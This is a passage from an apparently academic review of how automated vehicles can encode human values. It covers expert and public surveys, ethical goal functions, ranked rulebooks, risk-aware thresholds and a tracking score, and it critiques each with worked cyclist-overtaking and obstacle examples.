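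In the more permissive July 2025 preprint, Suryana and colleagues allowed the vehicle to break the law for comfort, efficiency or the environment, as long as it fully maintained safety. The passenger's meeting could therefore justify crossing the lines. Under the final version, the meeting alone could not, although relieving the cyclist's stress might. The preprint did not analyse the ranking task, which may explain the change. Both versions draw on the same interviews, so the order of priorities depends partly on which answers the researchers used and how they interpreted them.

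The ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the question, the cyclist had a safety concern and the passenger had an appointment, so the ranking mainly shows that the experts value safety above punctuality. They might have answered differently if the cyclist had only wanted more comfort or the passenger had needed to get to a hospital. Overtaking nearly always adds some risk, and the condition that the vehicle must "fully" maintain safety avoids the hardest question for designers, which is how much risk is acceptable.

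Suryana and colleagues say their results mainly reflect Western views. Their participants were also experts on vehicles, and the study did not recruit people as cyclists, passengers or residents. *Ethical and legal challenges of automated driving* (Diaz-Piedra, Liedo and colleagues, 2023) used workshops, interviews and focus groups to study how experts and other stakeholders prioritise values in everyday trade-offs.

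### From the Moral Machine to everyday scenarios

Surveys can reach far more people than interviews. The best-known survey on self-driving vehicles is the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Participants saw two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash and chose the one they preferred. The potential victims differed in number, age, gender and social status, among other things. Participants' preferences varied considerably between cultures.

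A common objection is that the survey told participants exactly who would die under each option, whereas a real vehicle can only estimate whether it will hit someone and how badly it will hurt them. Suryana and colleagues add that a choice between two extreme outcomes offers little guidance for ordinary driving, and they call for more attention to routine situations.

The choices also did not reveal people's reasons. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, point out that someone may spare a child because they think children are less able to get out of the way, or because they think everyone deserves a certain number of years of life. The first reason would also favour protecting a frail pensioner, but the second would count against doing so.

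Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, had already proposed a method intended to avoid these problems. Researchers list moral attributes, which are features of a situation that might matter to a decision. Members of the public then judge how important each attribute is in high-risk and low-risk scenarios, explain their answers and suggest missing attributes. Regulators check the results against the law, and the process repeats as society's values change. The paper contains no data of its own.

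The purpose is to build an ethical goal function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. In its simplest form, the score of an outcome x is

U(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Aᵢ(x) is the level of attribute i in that outcome, such as the amount of physical harm. The function uᵢ converts this level into a value, and the weight wᵢ sets how much the attribute counts. The vehicle adds up the weighted values for all the attributes. People need to know which attributes belong in the formula before they can choose the weights.

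### What 100 participants considered relevant

The 2025 study tested the method on 100 people whom the researchers recruited on campus and paid €10 each. All were between 18 and 34, and 73 were under 25. The researchers adapted their initial attributes from medical ethics, where doctors also weigh harm, cost and fairness. They wrote scenarios in pairs, with a high probability of harm in the critical scenario and a low probability in the non-critical one. In one critical scenario, the brakes of an empty vehicle fail as it approaches two similar-looking pedestrians, a cashier and a lawyer.

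Participants rated the relevance of every attribute in each scenario from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). For each attribute, the researchers calculated the mean rating in each scenario designed to test it and kept the highest mean, because they wanted to know whether the attribute was ever relevant. The table shows the results.

| Attribute | Critical scenarios | Non-critical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
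| Physical harm* | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm* | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility of the person at risk | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| "Fair innings" (an equal claim to a certain length of life) | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action* | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Damage to the vehicle itself* | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
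| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

*\* The difference between critical and non-critical scenarios is significant at about the 0.001 level.*

People gave more weight to legality and damage to the vehicle when little harm was likely, and more to physical and psychological harm when lives were at stake. Gros and colleagues conclude that the weights may need to change with the danger of the situation. This supports the call for everyday scenarios, since a survey confined to fatal crashes would have made it seem that people care little about the law or the condition of the car.

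However, the relevance ratings are not weights, because participants rated each attribute separately. They could give both physical harm and vehicle damage a 5 without saying how much of one would make up for the other. In the non-critical scenarios, vehicle damage scored almost as high as physical harm, but this does not mean that participants would accept an injury to prevent damage to the vehicle.

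The low rating for arrival time shows the same problem. Participants said safety should come first, but the researchers argue that a car's purpose is to get people somewhere in reasonable time, and that people could otherwise walk. They propose treating arrival time as the vehicle's goal and trading it off against safety. The proposal is sensible, but it goes beyond what the ratings show.

About half of the participants thought the original list of attributes was incomplete, and their suggestions led Gros and colleagues to add energy efficiency and environmental harm, which covers damage to nature, animals and property. The researchers are cautious about the individual scores because they were testing the method on a young and possibly biased sample.

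Estimating the weights requires a different kind of question. In discrete choice modelling, people choose between options that differ in several attributes, and researchers calculate which weights best explain the choices. Suppose people accept a pass at 1 metre instead of 1.5 metres only if it saves more than five minutes. Their choices then imply that half a metre of space is worth about five minutes. Passengers and cyclists would probably produce very different figures. Discrete choice modelling is one of the subjects of Gros's doctoral thesis, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026). In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues develop a quantitative goal function that represents society's moral preferences.

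### Generating scenarios from a model

In all these studies, researchers decided in advance which situations to show. Rakow and colleagues propose using a formal model of traffic to find the situations worth discussing. Their method has five steps, which they illustrate with a car that passes a cyclist too closely for comfort.

1. **Make coarse assumptions.** Developers start with a deliberately cautious set of assumptions about what stakeholders value. Here they assume that cyclists value comfort, and they model the car as giving it little priority, so that any conflict is likely to show up.
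2. **Model the interaction.** They build a simplified model of the car and the cyclist, including the goals, beliefs and possible actions of each. It covers their positions and the distance that the car's software treats as safe.
3. **Generate conflict scenarios.** They use simulation or reachability analysis, which systematically explores the states that a model can get into, to look for conflicts.
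4. **Discuss the scenarios with stakeholders.** The model is only approximate, so a conflict in it may not be a problem on the road. Developers show the scenarios to stakeholders and ask.
5. **Refine and repeat.** They correct the assumptions and the model, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results reflect stakeholders' expectations well enough.

The third step can search for conflicts using either the information available to the car or the true state of the model. Only a search of the true state finds the close-passing conflict, because the car has no information about the cyclist's discomfort.

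Real traffic is too complex to model in full, so Rakow and colleagues recommend an approach based on STAMP, an accident analysis method. In this approach, developers start with the overall structure of responsibilities and interactions and work down to the details.

In the fourth step, cyclists see the scene with different lighting and road surfaces, which introduces splash water and noise. The original model contains distances but no weather. If a cyclist objects to the spray, the developers can add water to the model and run the search again. They might then find that passing at 1.5 metres is acceptable on a dry road but causes a conflict on a wet one unless the car slows down.

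Rakow and colleagues illustrate the five steps with a worked example but report no trial with real stakeholders, so splash water and noise are only examples of what cyclists might mention. The method's practical value depends on things only a trial could measure, such as how many of the generated scenarios people consider realistic and how many rounds of discussion it takes to reach a stable result.

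A scenario description must be clear enough for stakeholders to discuss and exact enough for a computer to analyse. Rakow and colleagues suggest using Traffic Sequence Charts, a specification language that represents a traffic situation as a series of pictures with a precise mathematical meaning. Developers can turn a chart into an animation or let stakeholders play it out interactively. A cyclist and an engineer can then work from the same description, which reduces the risk of misunderstanding when someone translates a comment into code.

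### Repairing the design and testing the result

Once developers have found a conflict, they can change the vehicle's beliefs, behaviour or goals. The discovery of splash water adds new options to those for close passing:

- **Beliefs:** The car can use better sensors, or information from other vehicles, to find out where there is water on the road.
- **Behaviour:** It can pass more slowly on wet roads. Developers can also extend what a vehicle is able to do, for example by giving it new ways to signal its intentions.
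- **Goals:** The car can accept a later arrival in wet weather, or take a detour to avoid a narrow road.

Correcting the car's beliefs may be enough to resolve a conflict that exists only in its software. If a car stays behind a cyclist because it mistakes a dark patch of dry asphalt for a puddle, better sensing removes the conflict without the cyclist or the passenger giving anything up. When the road really is wet, the car also has to drive differently.

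Rakow and colleagues propose using the same scenarios as test cases. Developers could run the wet-road scenario with small variations in the cyclist's path or the car's estimate of the water, and check that the car keeps to the agreed priorities despite the uncertainty. Engineers already use scenarios to test safety, and a collision test is easy to judge because the car either hits something or does not. Before testing a value conflict, stakeholders or designers have to decide which goal should give way, and if they choose badly, a car can pass every test and still treat cyclists poorly.

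Some problems will appear only after the vehicle is on the road, so Rakow and colleagues also want people to be able to report behaviour they object to, either at the time or later. Developers would compare each report with the vehicle's log. If a cyclist complains that a car was intimidating, but the log contains only distance and speed and both look normal, the developers cannot tell what went wrong. They can then start recording road conditions so they can explain the next complaint. If the log already shows that the road was wet, they can reconstruct the conflict, add it to the model and create a new test.

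The conflict model gives some guidance on what to record, because it identifies the goals, beliefs and actions that contribute to a conflict. But it gives no guidance on factors it leaves out. Recording everything to avoid missing those factors would create the tension between transparency and privacy that *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* describes. A detailed log that helps explain what happened to one cyclist also records the movements of many people who never complained.

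### Missing values, disagreements and preferences

A reachability analysis explores only what the developers put into the model, so even an exhaustive one can miss a value. In the cyclist example, someone had to think of showing a wet road before anyone could object to the spray. Residents whose street becomes a shortcut for self-driving cars may not appear in a model of cars and cyclists. Gros and colleagues hoped in 2024 that a sufficiently large and representative sample would produce an exhaustive list of attributes. A larger sample helps, but nobody can tell from the list whether it is complete. Complaints can reveal some of what is missing, but a child, or an adult who has given up cycling out of fear, is unlikely to file one.

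Stakeholders may also understand each other and still disagree. If cyclists want cars to leave 2 metres and drivers want to pass on roads where only 1.5 metres is possible, more discussion may clarify both positions without resolving the disagreement. The five steps include no rule for deciding whose view prevails. Gros and colleagues let the legislator choose which attributes to use, while Suryana and colleagues give priority to the most vulnerable. Both answers are reasonable, but they can conflict when a legislature favours drivers. Choosing between them is a political and moral decision that cannot be settled by interviews or surveys.

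A preference is not a moral requirement just because it is popular, since a majority may want something that would be unfair to a minority. A concern can also matter when few people raise it. Only one of the 18 experts mentioned environmental impact when asked what a vehicle should consider, but the damage from emissions does not depend on how many experts bring it up.

In Gros and colleagues' classification, a person's family status can count under psychological harm, because more people grieve when a parent dies, or under social status, because considering it means treating some people as more valuable than others. Participants gave psychological harm the second-highest rating in critical scenarios and social status the lowest. Designers could therefore cite the same survey to support a vehicle that protects parents first or one that ignores whether people have children, depending on how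 they classify family status.

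## Writing values as ranked rules

Interviews and surveys can give designers a list of goals and some idea of which matter more. A planner still needs a way to compare two trajectories when each does better on a different goal. Designers can write every goal as a rule and rank the rules, so that a less important rule never overrides a more important one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea for the cars of nuTonomy, a subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Censi and colleagues call the ranked set of rules a rulebook.

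### Rules that measure violations

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, zero or higher, for how badly the outcome violates the rule. Zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, not just the car's.

The size of the number matters because the car will sometimes have to break a rule. Suppose a rule gives 0 to any drive that stays below the speed limit and 1 to any other. Once the car has exceeded the limit to get out of danger, this rule gives it no reason to slow down again. If the rule instead counts the seconds above the limit, the car will slow down as soon as it can. Likewise, a rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to them, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision will still brake. Unlike hard constraints, these rules do not forbid any outcome outright,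 because every available outcome may be bad and the car must still do something.

A rulebook is a finite set of rules ranked by priority in what mathematicians call a preorder. One rule can rank above another, two can rank equally, or two can be incomparable, with no ranking between them. If rule A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C.

The order of the rules produces an order of the outcomes. Write r(x) for how badly outcome x violates rule r. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds:

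For every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ that ranks above r has r′(x) < r′(y).

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. If y is not also at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. Censi and colleagues prove that these comparisons never go in a circle, and that two outcomes tie only if they violate every rule to the same degree. When the rules form a single ranked list, the result is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

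### Four ways around an obstacle

In the main example, a car approaches an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. Trajectory a leads straight to the obstacle. Trajectory b stays in the lane and passes close to it, while c and d cross the lane boundary to leave more room. In the table, 1 means the trajectory violates the rule.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance from obstacle | Path length |
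|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Suppose the blockage rule ranks highest and the path length rule lowest, with the lane keeping and clearance rules in between and incomparable to each other. Trajectories b, c and d are all better than a because they avoid the blockage, which satisfies the highest-ranked rule. Trajectory c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise the same. But b and c are incomparable, because one passes too close, the other leaves the lane, and both satisfy the only higher rule.

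Ranking the two middle rules gives a complete order. From best to worst, it is b, c, d, a if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and c, d, b, a if clearance ranks above lane keeping. In planning experiments for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, the same change of ranking determined whether the car stayed in its lane beside a stationary vehicle or crossed the lane boundary to give the vehicle more room.

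Censi and colleagues consider incomparability an advantage because it leaves implementers free to choose details of the behaviour "that we do not care about". But two rules may also lack a ranking because people care a great deal about which comes first and disagree. If the obstacle is a cyclist instead of a parked car, choosing between b and c means choosing between the cyclist's comfort and the law, and the manufacturer would make that choice. Censi and colleagues partly accept this point, writing that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

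The freedom is also temporary, because nuTonomy's developers resolve the remaining ambiguities until they have a complete order for the planner. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) requires a complete order from the start, in which any two rules are either ranked or equal. Its controller first tries to satisfy every rule and, if it cannot, relaxes them according to their priority. The paper also uses the controller to grade recorded drives, and a drive fails if the controller can find a trajectory that violates the rules less. The grade therefore depends on every ranking, including any chosen only because the software required one.

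### Collisions that are someone else's fault

Now suppose the car cannot stop before the obstacle, and the only way around it leads into an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues rank a rule against collisions in which the car is at fault above a rule against collisions that a third party causes. Swerving into the oncoming vehicle would be the car's fault, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

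They tested the idea by making the planner believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. They measured violation by the car's expected speed at impact. With a single rule for all collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. With separate rules, it avoided fault by staying in its lane, but it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed, which made the collision worse by the experiment's measure.

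There is a good argument for accepting this, since the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong and would suffer for someone else's mistake if the car swerved. But a strict ranking goes much further than this argument, because it counts the slightest collision that is the car's fault as worse than the most violent one that is not. With only these two rules, a car would run into a pedestrian who had stepped out without looking rather than scrape a parked car. Designers can avoid this by ranking harm to people above both rules, but fault then matters only when the expected harm to people is exactly equal.

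The two rules also assume that the car can work out who is at fault before the collision, and that whoever is at fault should bear the harm. A child who runs into the road may cause a collision, but few people would say that the child should therefore bear the harm. The manufacturer has a financial interest in avoiding collisions for which it is liable, whether or not this reduces injuries.

### Changing a rulebook

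Traffic rules differ between countries but have much in common, so designers may want to start from a shared rulebook and adapt it. Censi and colleagues prove that three operations preserve every strict preference that the rulebook already contains:

- **Priority refinement** adds a ranking between rules that had none, as with lane keeping and clearance.
- **Aggregation** merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their violations together with positive weights.
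- **Augmentation** adds a new rule below all the others.

If one outcome does better on the first of two equally ranked rules and another does better on the second, the outcomes cannot be compared until someone merges the rules. The comparison then depends on the weight given to each rule. In one experiment, a car had to change lanes near a junction, and its planner summed a penalty for turning sharply and a penalty for changing lanes late. The car's path depended on the weight of the turning penalty.

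A new rule has to go at the bottom because it could otherwise reverse earlier verdicts. In the obstacle example, c is better than d because it is shorter. Suppose designers add a rule against splashing people at the roadside, and c goes through a puddle while d does not. If the new rule ranks above path length, d becomes better than c. If it ranks below path length, c is still better, because the new rule can only break ties.

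This makes the safe way of adding a rule almost useless for values that designers discover late. If cyclists complain about spray after the rulebook is finished, a rule at the bottom would protect them only when two trajectories had exactly the same length and did equally well on everything else. For the rule to affect more choices, designers have to insert it higher up, which may change old verdicts, and then recheck the results. Some verdicts ought to change when designers learn that they have overlooked a value, but they cannot use the theorem to work out which ones.

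The checking could take a lot of work. NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019, for a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. The only part of the ranking they considered settled was that human safety comes first.

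### Comparing a rulebook with human judgement

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, February 2026), the largest public rulebook of this kind, collects 19 driving objectives from earlier research and gives a formula for measuring violations of each. For speeding, the violation is the square of the highest excess speed. For a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, it is the kinetic energy the car loses plus the energy the person gains.

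Nineteen rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders, so the researchers sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. Their default order puts rules critical to safety first, such as avoiding collisions, then staying on the correct part of the road, keeping clear of others, behaving predictably and taking precautions. Progress towards the destination and passenger comfort come last. Users can change the order for different situations. For an ambulance on duty, for example, they might rank progress above staying on the correct side of the road.

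Chang and colleagues summarize a whole drive with a single number, the error value. Each rule has a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules that rank below it, and the error value is the sum of the weights of the rules the car violated. In an example with four rules, the weights from top to bottom are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a drive with a collision and too little clearance on the right scores 8 + 1 = 9. Each rule weighs more than all the rules below it combined, so minor violations can never add up to a major one. However, the error value records whether the car violated a rule but not how badly. A scraped bumper and a fatal crash both add 8, so the error value omits the information about severity that the violation measures were designed to provide.

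The researchers compared their rulebook with Reasonable Crowd, a dataset in which people chose between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. The default rulebook, which its designers wrote without using the dataset, agreed with the group's preference for 80.9% of the pairs, close to the median participant's rate of about 84%. A random forest, a statistical model trained on such choices, reached 82.3%.

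The test left out progress and comfort because the dataset did not allow the researchers to include them, so it did not measure how people weigh a passenger's time against the law or a cyclist's comfort. Chang and colleagues argue that adding these rules would not have lowered the agreement because the rules rank last, but this assumes that the participants ranked them last too.

Choosing the best order of groups separately for each scenario raised agreement to 86%, though some of this gain may come from fitting the order to the same choices used to measure agreement. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car, and the default rulebook favoured evasive manoeuvres, such as changing lanes, to restore the clearance. Most participants wanted the car to hold its course. The researchers suggest that people did not blame the car for a lack of clearance that the pedestrians had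 caused. This gives some support to distinguishing violations by who is responsible, at least when nobody gets hurt.

### How the measure can decide the verdict

Chang and colleagues also changed how they measured some violations without changing the ranking. In one variant, a car counted as being on the correct side of the road if its centre was there, even if part of its body was not. This changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs and lowered agreement with people from 81% to 79%. Another variant sorted nearby vehicles into front, left and right by the direction the car was pointing instead of by its future path. This changed only 23 preferences, but it changed which rule decided the comparison in 251 cases. A rulebook's explanation of a car's decision can therefore depend on a technical definition even when the decision does not.

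A third variant added all the shortfalls in clearance from other vehicles instead of taking the largest. It changed only six preferences in this dataset, but the difference could matter a lot to a cyclist with a car close behind. If the rule takes the largest shortfall, following slightly too closely for a minute is no worse than doing so for a second. If it adds the shortfalls, a long period of following too closely may count as worse than one brief, very close pass. Xiao and colleagues likewise let designers combine violations by taking a maximum, a sum or an integral over time, and this choice determines whether prolonged discomfort counts.

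### Failures in two driving agents

ScenicRules also includes simulated traffic scenarios for finding failures. Chang and colleagues used 200 common situations and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from California collision reports. A search program ran each scenario 30 times, varying details such as speeds to look for violations. The researchers tested a simple rule-based planner, which follows a given path, and a policy that had learned to drive by trial and error in simulation.

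In common situations without pedestrians, the rule-based planner violated at least one rule in 76.6% of runs and the learned policy in 96.9%. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the figures were 99.3% and 96.5%. Despite these similar rates in near-accidents, the rule-based planner had an average error value of 0.470 and the learned policy 0.252, on a scale from 0 (no violations) to 1 (every rule violated). The rule-based planner therefore tended to violate more rules, or more important ones.

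The same scenario could also produce different kinds of failure. In one scenario, the car was going straight through a junction when an oncoming vehicle turned across its path. The car hit the vehicle in one run, and in another it swerved to avoid the vehicle and left the drivable area.

These percentages do not show how often commercial self-driving cars break rules, because both agents were basic, the search was designed to find failures, and a run counted even if it had only one minor violation.

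### When a tiny gain outweighs everything else

Under a strict ranking, the car behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines waits if staying within the lines and leaving the cyclist enough room both rank above punctuality. It waits whether the delay is one minute or one hour. Only one of Suryana and colleagues' experts gave that answer. Designers could add a rule against following closely, because it causes the cyclist stress, and rank it above staying within the lines. But the car would then break the law to reduce the cyclist's stress even slightly. Wherever designers rank the rule, it can't capture the view that a lot of stress justifies crossing the lines but a little does not.

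Uncertainty makes this problem worse, because nearly every manoeuvre carries a small risk of collision. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and is more likely to do so if the car slows down, because they may think it is giving way.

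| Manoeuvre | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Speed at impact if one does | Cost under lower rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 15 m/s | none |
| Slow down gently | 1% | about 13 m/s | slight delay to traffic |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | no collision | delay and discomfort |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | no collision | leaves the lane |

The rules rank avoiding pedestrians first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them. If the planner minimises the expected violation of each rule in turn, stopping and moving over tie on the first rule, but stopping does better on the second because the car stays in its lane. The car would then brake hard for any similar group of people on a pavement, to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk.

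Wongpiromsarn's solution is to give each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The risk measure turns the range of possible violations into one number, such as the average, the worst case, or the average of the worst few per cent of cases. The rule then counts only the excess:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

All trajectories below the threshold are equally good under that rule, so the lower rules can choose between them.

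In the example, this allows any of the four manoeuvres to win without a change in the ranking. If a collision risk of one in a thousand is acceptable, the car keeps its speed. If not, it moves over if the lane-keeping rule lets it leave its lane by a metre, and stops otherwise. Suppose instead that the planner evaluates only the worst case and accepts an impact at 14 m/s but not at 15. If the car may not leave its lane by a metre, it then slows down gently, even though this makes a collision ten times more likely. Moving over looks harmless partly because the model contains no oncoming traffic. In the Romanian incident that inspired the example, a Tesla swerved around a person who had fallen onto the road, and the Tesla hit an oncoming car.

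Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best for every choice of measures and thresholds, but proves that the choice of a trajectory can always be explained. If the chosen trajectory has a higher excess risk than an alternative under one rule, it must do better in some possible situation under a rule that does not rank lower. A regulator can use this explanation to see which rule decided the matter, but not to judge whether the thresholds were reasonable. By definition, any trajectory that stays within every threshold is optimal, so a manufacturer that set loose enough thresholds could call almost any driving optimal.

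### Applying a rulebook in real time

A moving car has only a fraction of a second to compare its options. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, September 2026) presents a method that goes through the rules from top to bottom. At each rule, it passes on to the next only the options within the risk threshold or, if there are none, those that exceed it by the least. Computing these sets exactly would take too long, so the program approximates them and reports how far its answer could be from the best one.

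In a simulated motorway merge, the rules were to avoid collisions, avoid making the car behind brake hard, keep a gap of three seconds, and drive comfortably, in that order of priority. The program had 50 milliseconds and found its final answer within 22. The answer met the thresholds for the first three rules and reduced the excess discomfort from 0.60 to 0.40. These times leave out the simulations that estimated the risks, and the program needed about 370 estimates. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network would usually supply these estimates in practice, but the guarantees do not yet account for the network's errors.

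The thresholds in this test matter as much as the speed. The gap rule required three seconds but allowed a shortfall of two, averaged over the worst tenth of cases. A merge could therefore satisfy the rule with gaps averaging about one second in those cases. The method also needs a complete ranking. Any option that is best under a completed ranking is also best under the original incomplete one, but whoever completes the ranking decides which of the original's best options the car takes.

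In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (July 2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, mainly at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, gave up strict ranking to gain speed. Their controller sorts rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. It adds up penalties for all four, with weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1, instead of solving one tier after another. It makes a new plan ten times a second. With a time limit, planning took a median of 28 milliseconds and at most 104, slightly more than the 100 available.

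The researchers tested the controller in simulation on 150 scenarios from real traffic recorded by Waymo. Its average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human drivers. The gap was larger on some rules, at 2.3 percentage points for the speed limit and 2.9 points for the rule against driving on non-traversable surfaces. When the researchers gave all four tiers the same weight, the average gap on the 16 rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points, so the priorities did affect compliance. But 12 of the evaluation's 25 rules, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, had no term of their own in the controller, so a good score on those rules may only mean that the situation seldom arose.

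The controller also records how far it relaxed each rule, so engineers can check its compromises afterwards. It relaxed the rule about staying near the planned route in about 17% of time steps and the rule about keeping a safe distance from other road users in 2.5%.

Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that the weights favour the higher tiers but do not guarantee their priority. The penalty is the weight multiplied by the square of the violation, so exceeding the speed limit by 1 m/s for one time step incurs a penalty of 100,000. Intruding 3 centimetres into the safety margin at the edge of the road incurs only 90,000, although that rule belongs to the highest tier. If these were the only two options, the controller would intrude into the margin, whereas a strict ranking would make it speed.

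## Writing values as weights, claims and shares of risk

Designers who find a strict ranking of rules too rigid can use a weighted sum instead, so that a large gain on one value can make up for a small loss on another.

Decision analysts call this multi-attribute utility, and the ethical goal function of Gros and colleagues is an example. *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* offers a general version for driving, with a tree of objectives, possible measures for them and utility functions that combine the measures. Governments, manufacturers and passengers can each adapt all three to their own ethical outlook, then use a simulation to examine the trade-offs.

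A weight means little until someone fixes the scale of the quantity it multiplies. Suppose a designer gives equal weight to the cyclist's space, on a scale from 0 to 1.5 metres, and to delay, on a scale from 0 to 10 minutes. Then 15 centimetres of space is worth one minute of delay. If the delay scale runs to 60 minutes instead, the same weights make 15 centimetres worth six minutes.

### Tracking human reasons

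Suryana and colleagues' expert interviews were based on the idea of meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out in a philosophical account in 2018. Meaningful human control requires that a system be traceable to a responsible person and responsive to human reasons. This suggests that the scores should measure the second condition, known as the tracking condition. The relevant reasons include the values, plans and intentions of everyone concerned, including policymakers and others whom the vehicle affects only indirectly.

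Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned the tracking condition into a score. Their method does not plan the vehicle's path. It grades the trajectories that a planner proposes:

S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(T)

Fᵢⱼ(T) measures how well trajectory T satisfies reason j of person i. At each time step, a function gives the reason a score from 0 to 1, and F is the average of these scores over the trajectory. The weights αᵢⱼ set how much each reason matters to that person, and wᵢ sets how much the person counts. Each kind of weight adds up to 1. The balance factor B(w) lowers the overall score when the people's weights are unequal.

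The researchers tried the score on a simulation of a real incident, in which Tesla's driving software stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road and a human driver overtook illegally. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with two 3.5-metre lanes, a 30 km/h speed limit and no oncoming traffic. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough space and no car close behind for long. Each person has one reason and a weight of one third.

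When the score drops below 0.7, the system generates four alternatives: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, or continuing to follow. Surprisingly, when the cyclist had as much weight as everyone else, the overtake with the smallest gap scored highest and following scored lowest.

### Why the closest pass won

Each penalty multiplies a score by e^(−0.2x), where x is the number of metres over the line, metres too close to the cyclist, or seconds of following beyond what the driver or cyclist will tolerate. One unit of any of these reduces the score to about 82% of its value. The formula therefore gives the same penalty for being one metre too close to the cyclist as for following one second too long, and Suryana and colleagues give no evidence that the two are equivalent.

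The penalties for distance are also mild. A car 3.5 metres over the line, a full lane's width, still gets 0.50 from the policymaker. If the cyclist wants 1.5 metres of space, the distance part of the cyclist's score is still 0.74 when the car touches the bicycle, although a planner would presumably reject a collision before scoring it.

Averaging over time softens brief violations further, while the penalty for following keeps growing. Suppose that the driver and the cyclist both run out of patience at the start of a ten-second period. The car can keep following at the distance the cyclist wants, or it can overtake in four seconds and then get clear. The close pass is one metre over the line and one metre nearer than the cyclist wants. The wide pass is two metres over the line and leaves enough space. The formulas give these scores:

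| Trajectory | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep following | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.622 |
| Close pass | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.876 |
| Wide pass | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.873 |

The close pass scores only 0.003 higher than the wide one, but its lead is systematic. The cyclist's score is the distance score multiplied by a comfort score that falls while the car is nearby, so the longer the car has followed, the less an extra metre of space adds. In this example, the wide pass has the higher momentary score only during the first second after the cyclist's patience runs out. After that, the policymaker loses more from the extra metre than the cyclist gains. If both people's patience runs out together, the momentary score takes about three seconds to fall below 0.7, so the formula already favours the close pass by the time the system looks for a way past.

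The shape of the penalty also discourages compromise. The first metre over the line adds 0.18 to the policymaker's penalty and the second adds only 0.15, and the same is true of metres taken from the cyclist. Two metres of violation therefore add less to the total penalty if one person bears both than if two people bear one each. This may be why Suryana and colleagues don't associate the medium-gap overtake with any particular priority. In their tests, strong priority for the driver favoured overtaking with a small gap, priority for the cyclist favoured a large gap, and priority for the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which trajectory is chosen.

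The researchers acknowledge that a police officer might regard compliance as all or nothing. In the ten-second example, a policymaker who gives 0 to any trajectory that crosses the line would lower the average for the close pass to 0.57, below the 0.62 for following. The car would stay behind the cyclist, even though everyone's weight is still one third.

### What the balance factor can and cannot do

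Tracking fails if the system ignores a relevant person altogether, and the balance factor is meant to discourage this. With n people and an ideal weight w* of 1/n for each, the printed formula is

B(w) = (1 − RMS(w − w*) / √(Σ w*²)) × min(wᵢ / w*)

RMS is the root mean square, which measures the typical difference between the actual and ideal weights. B is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is 0.

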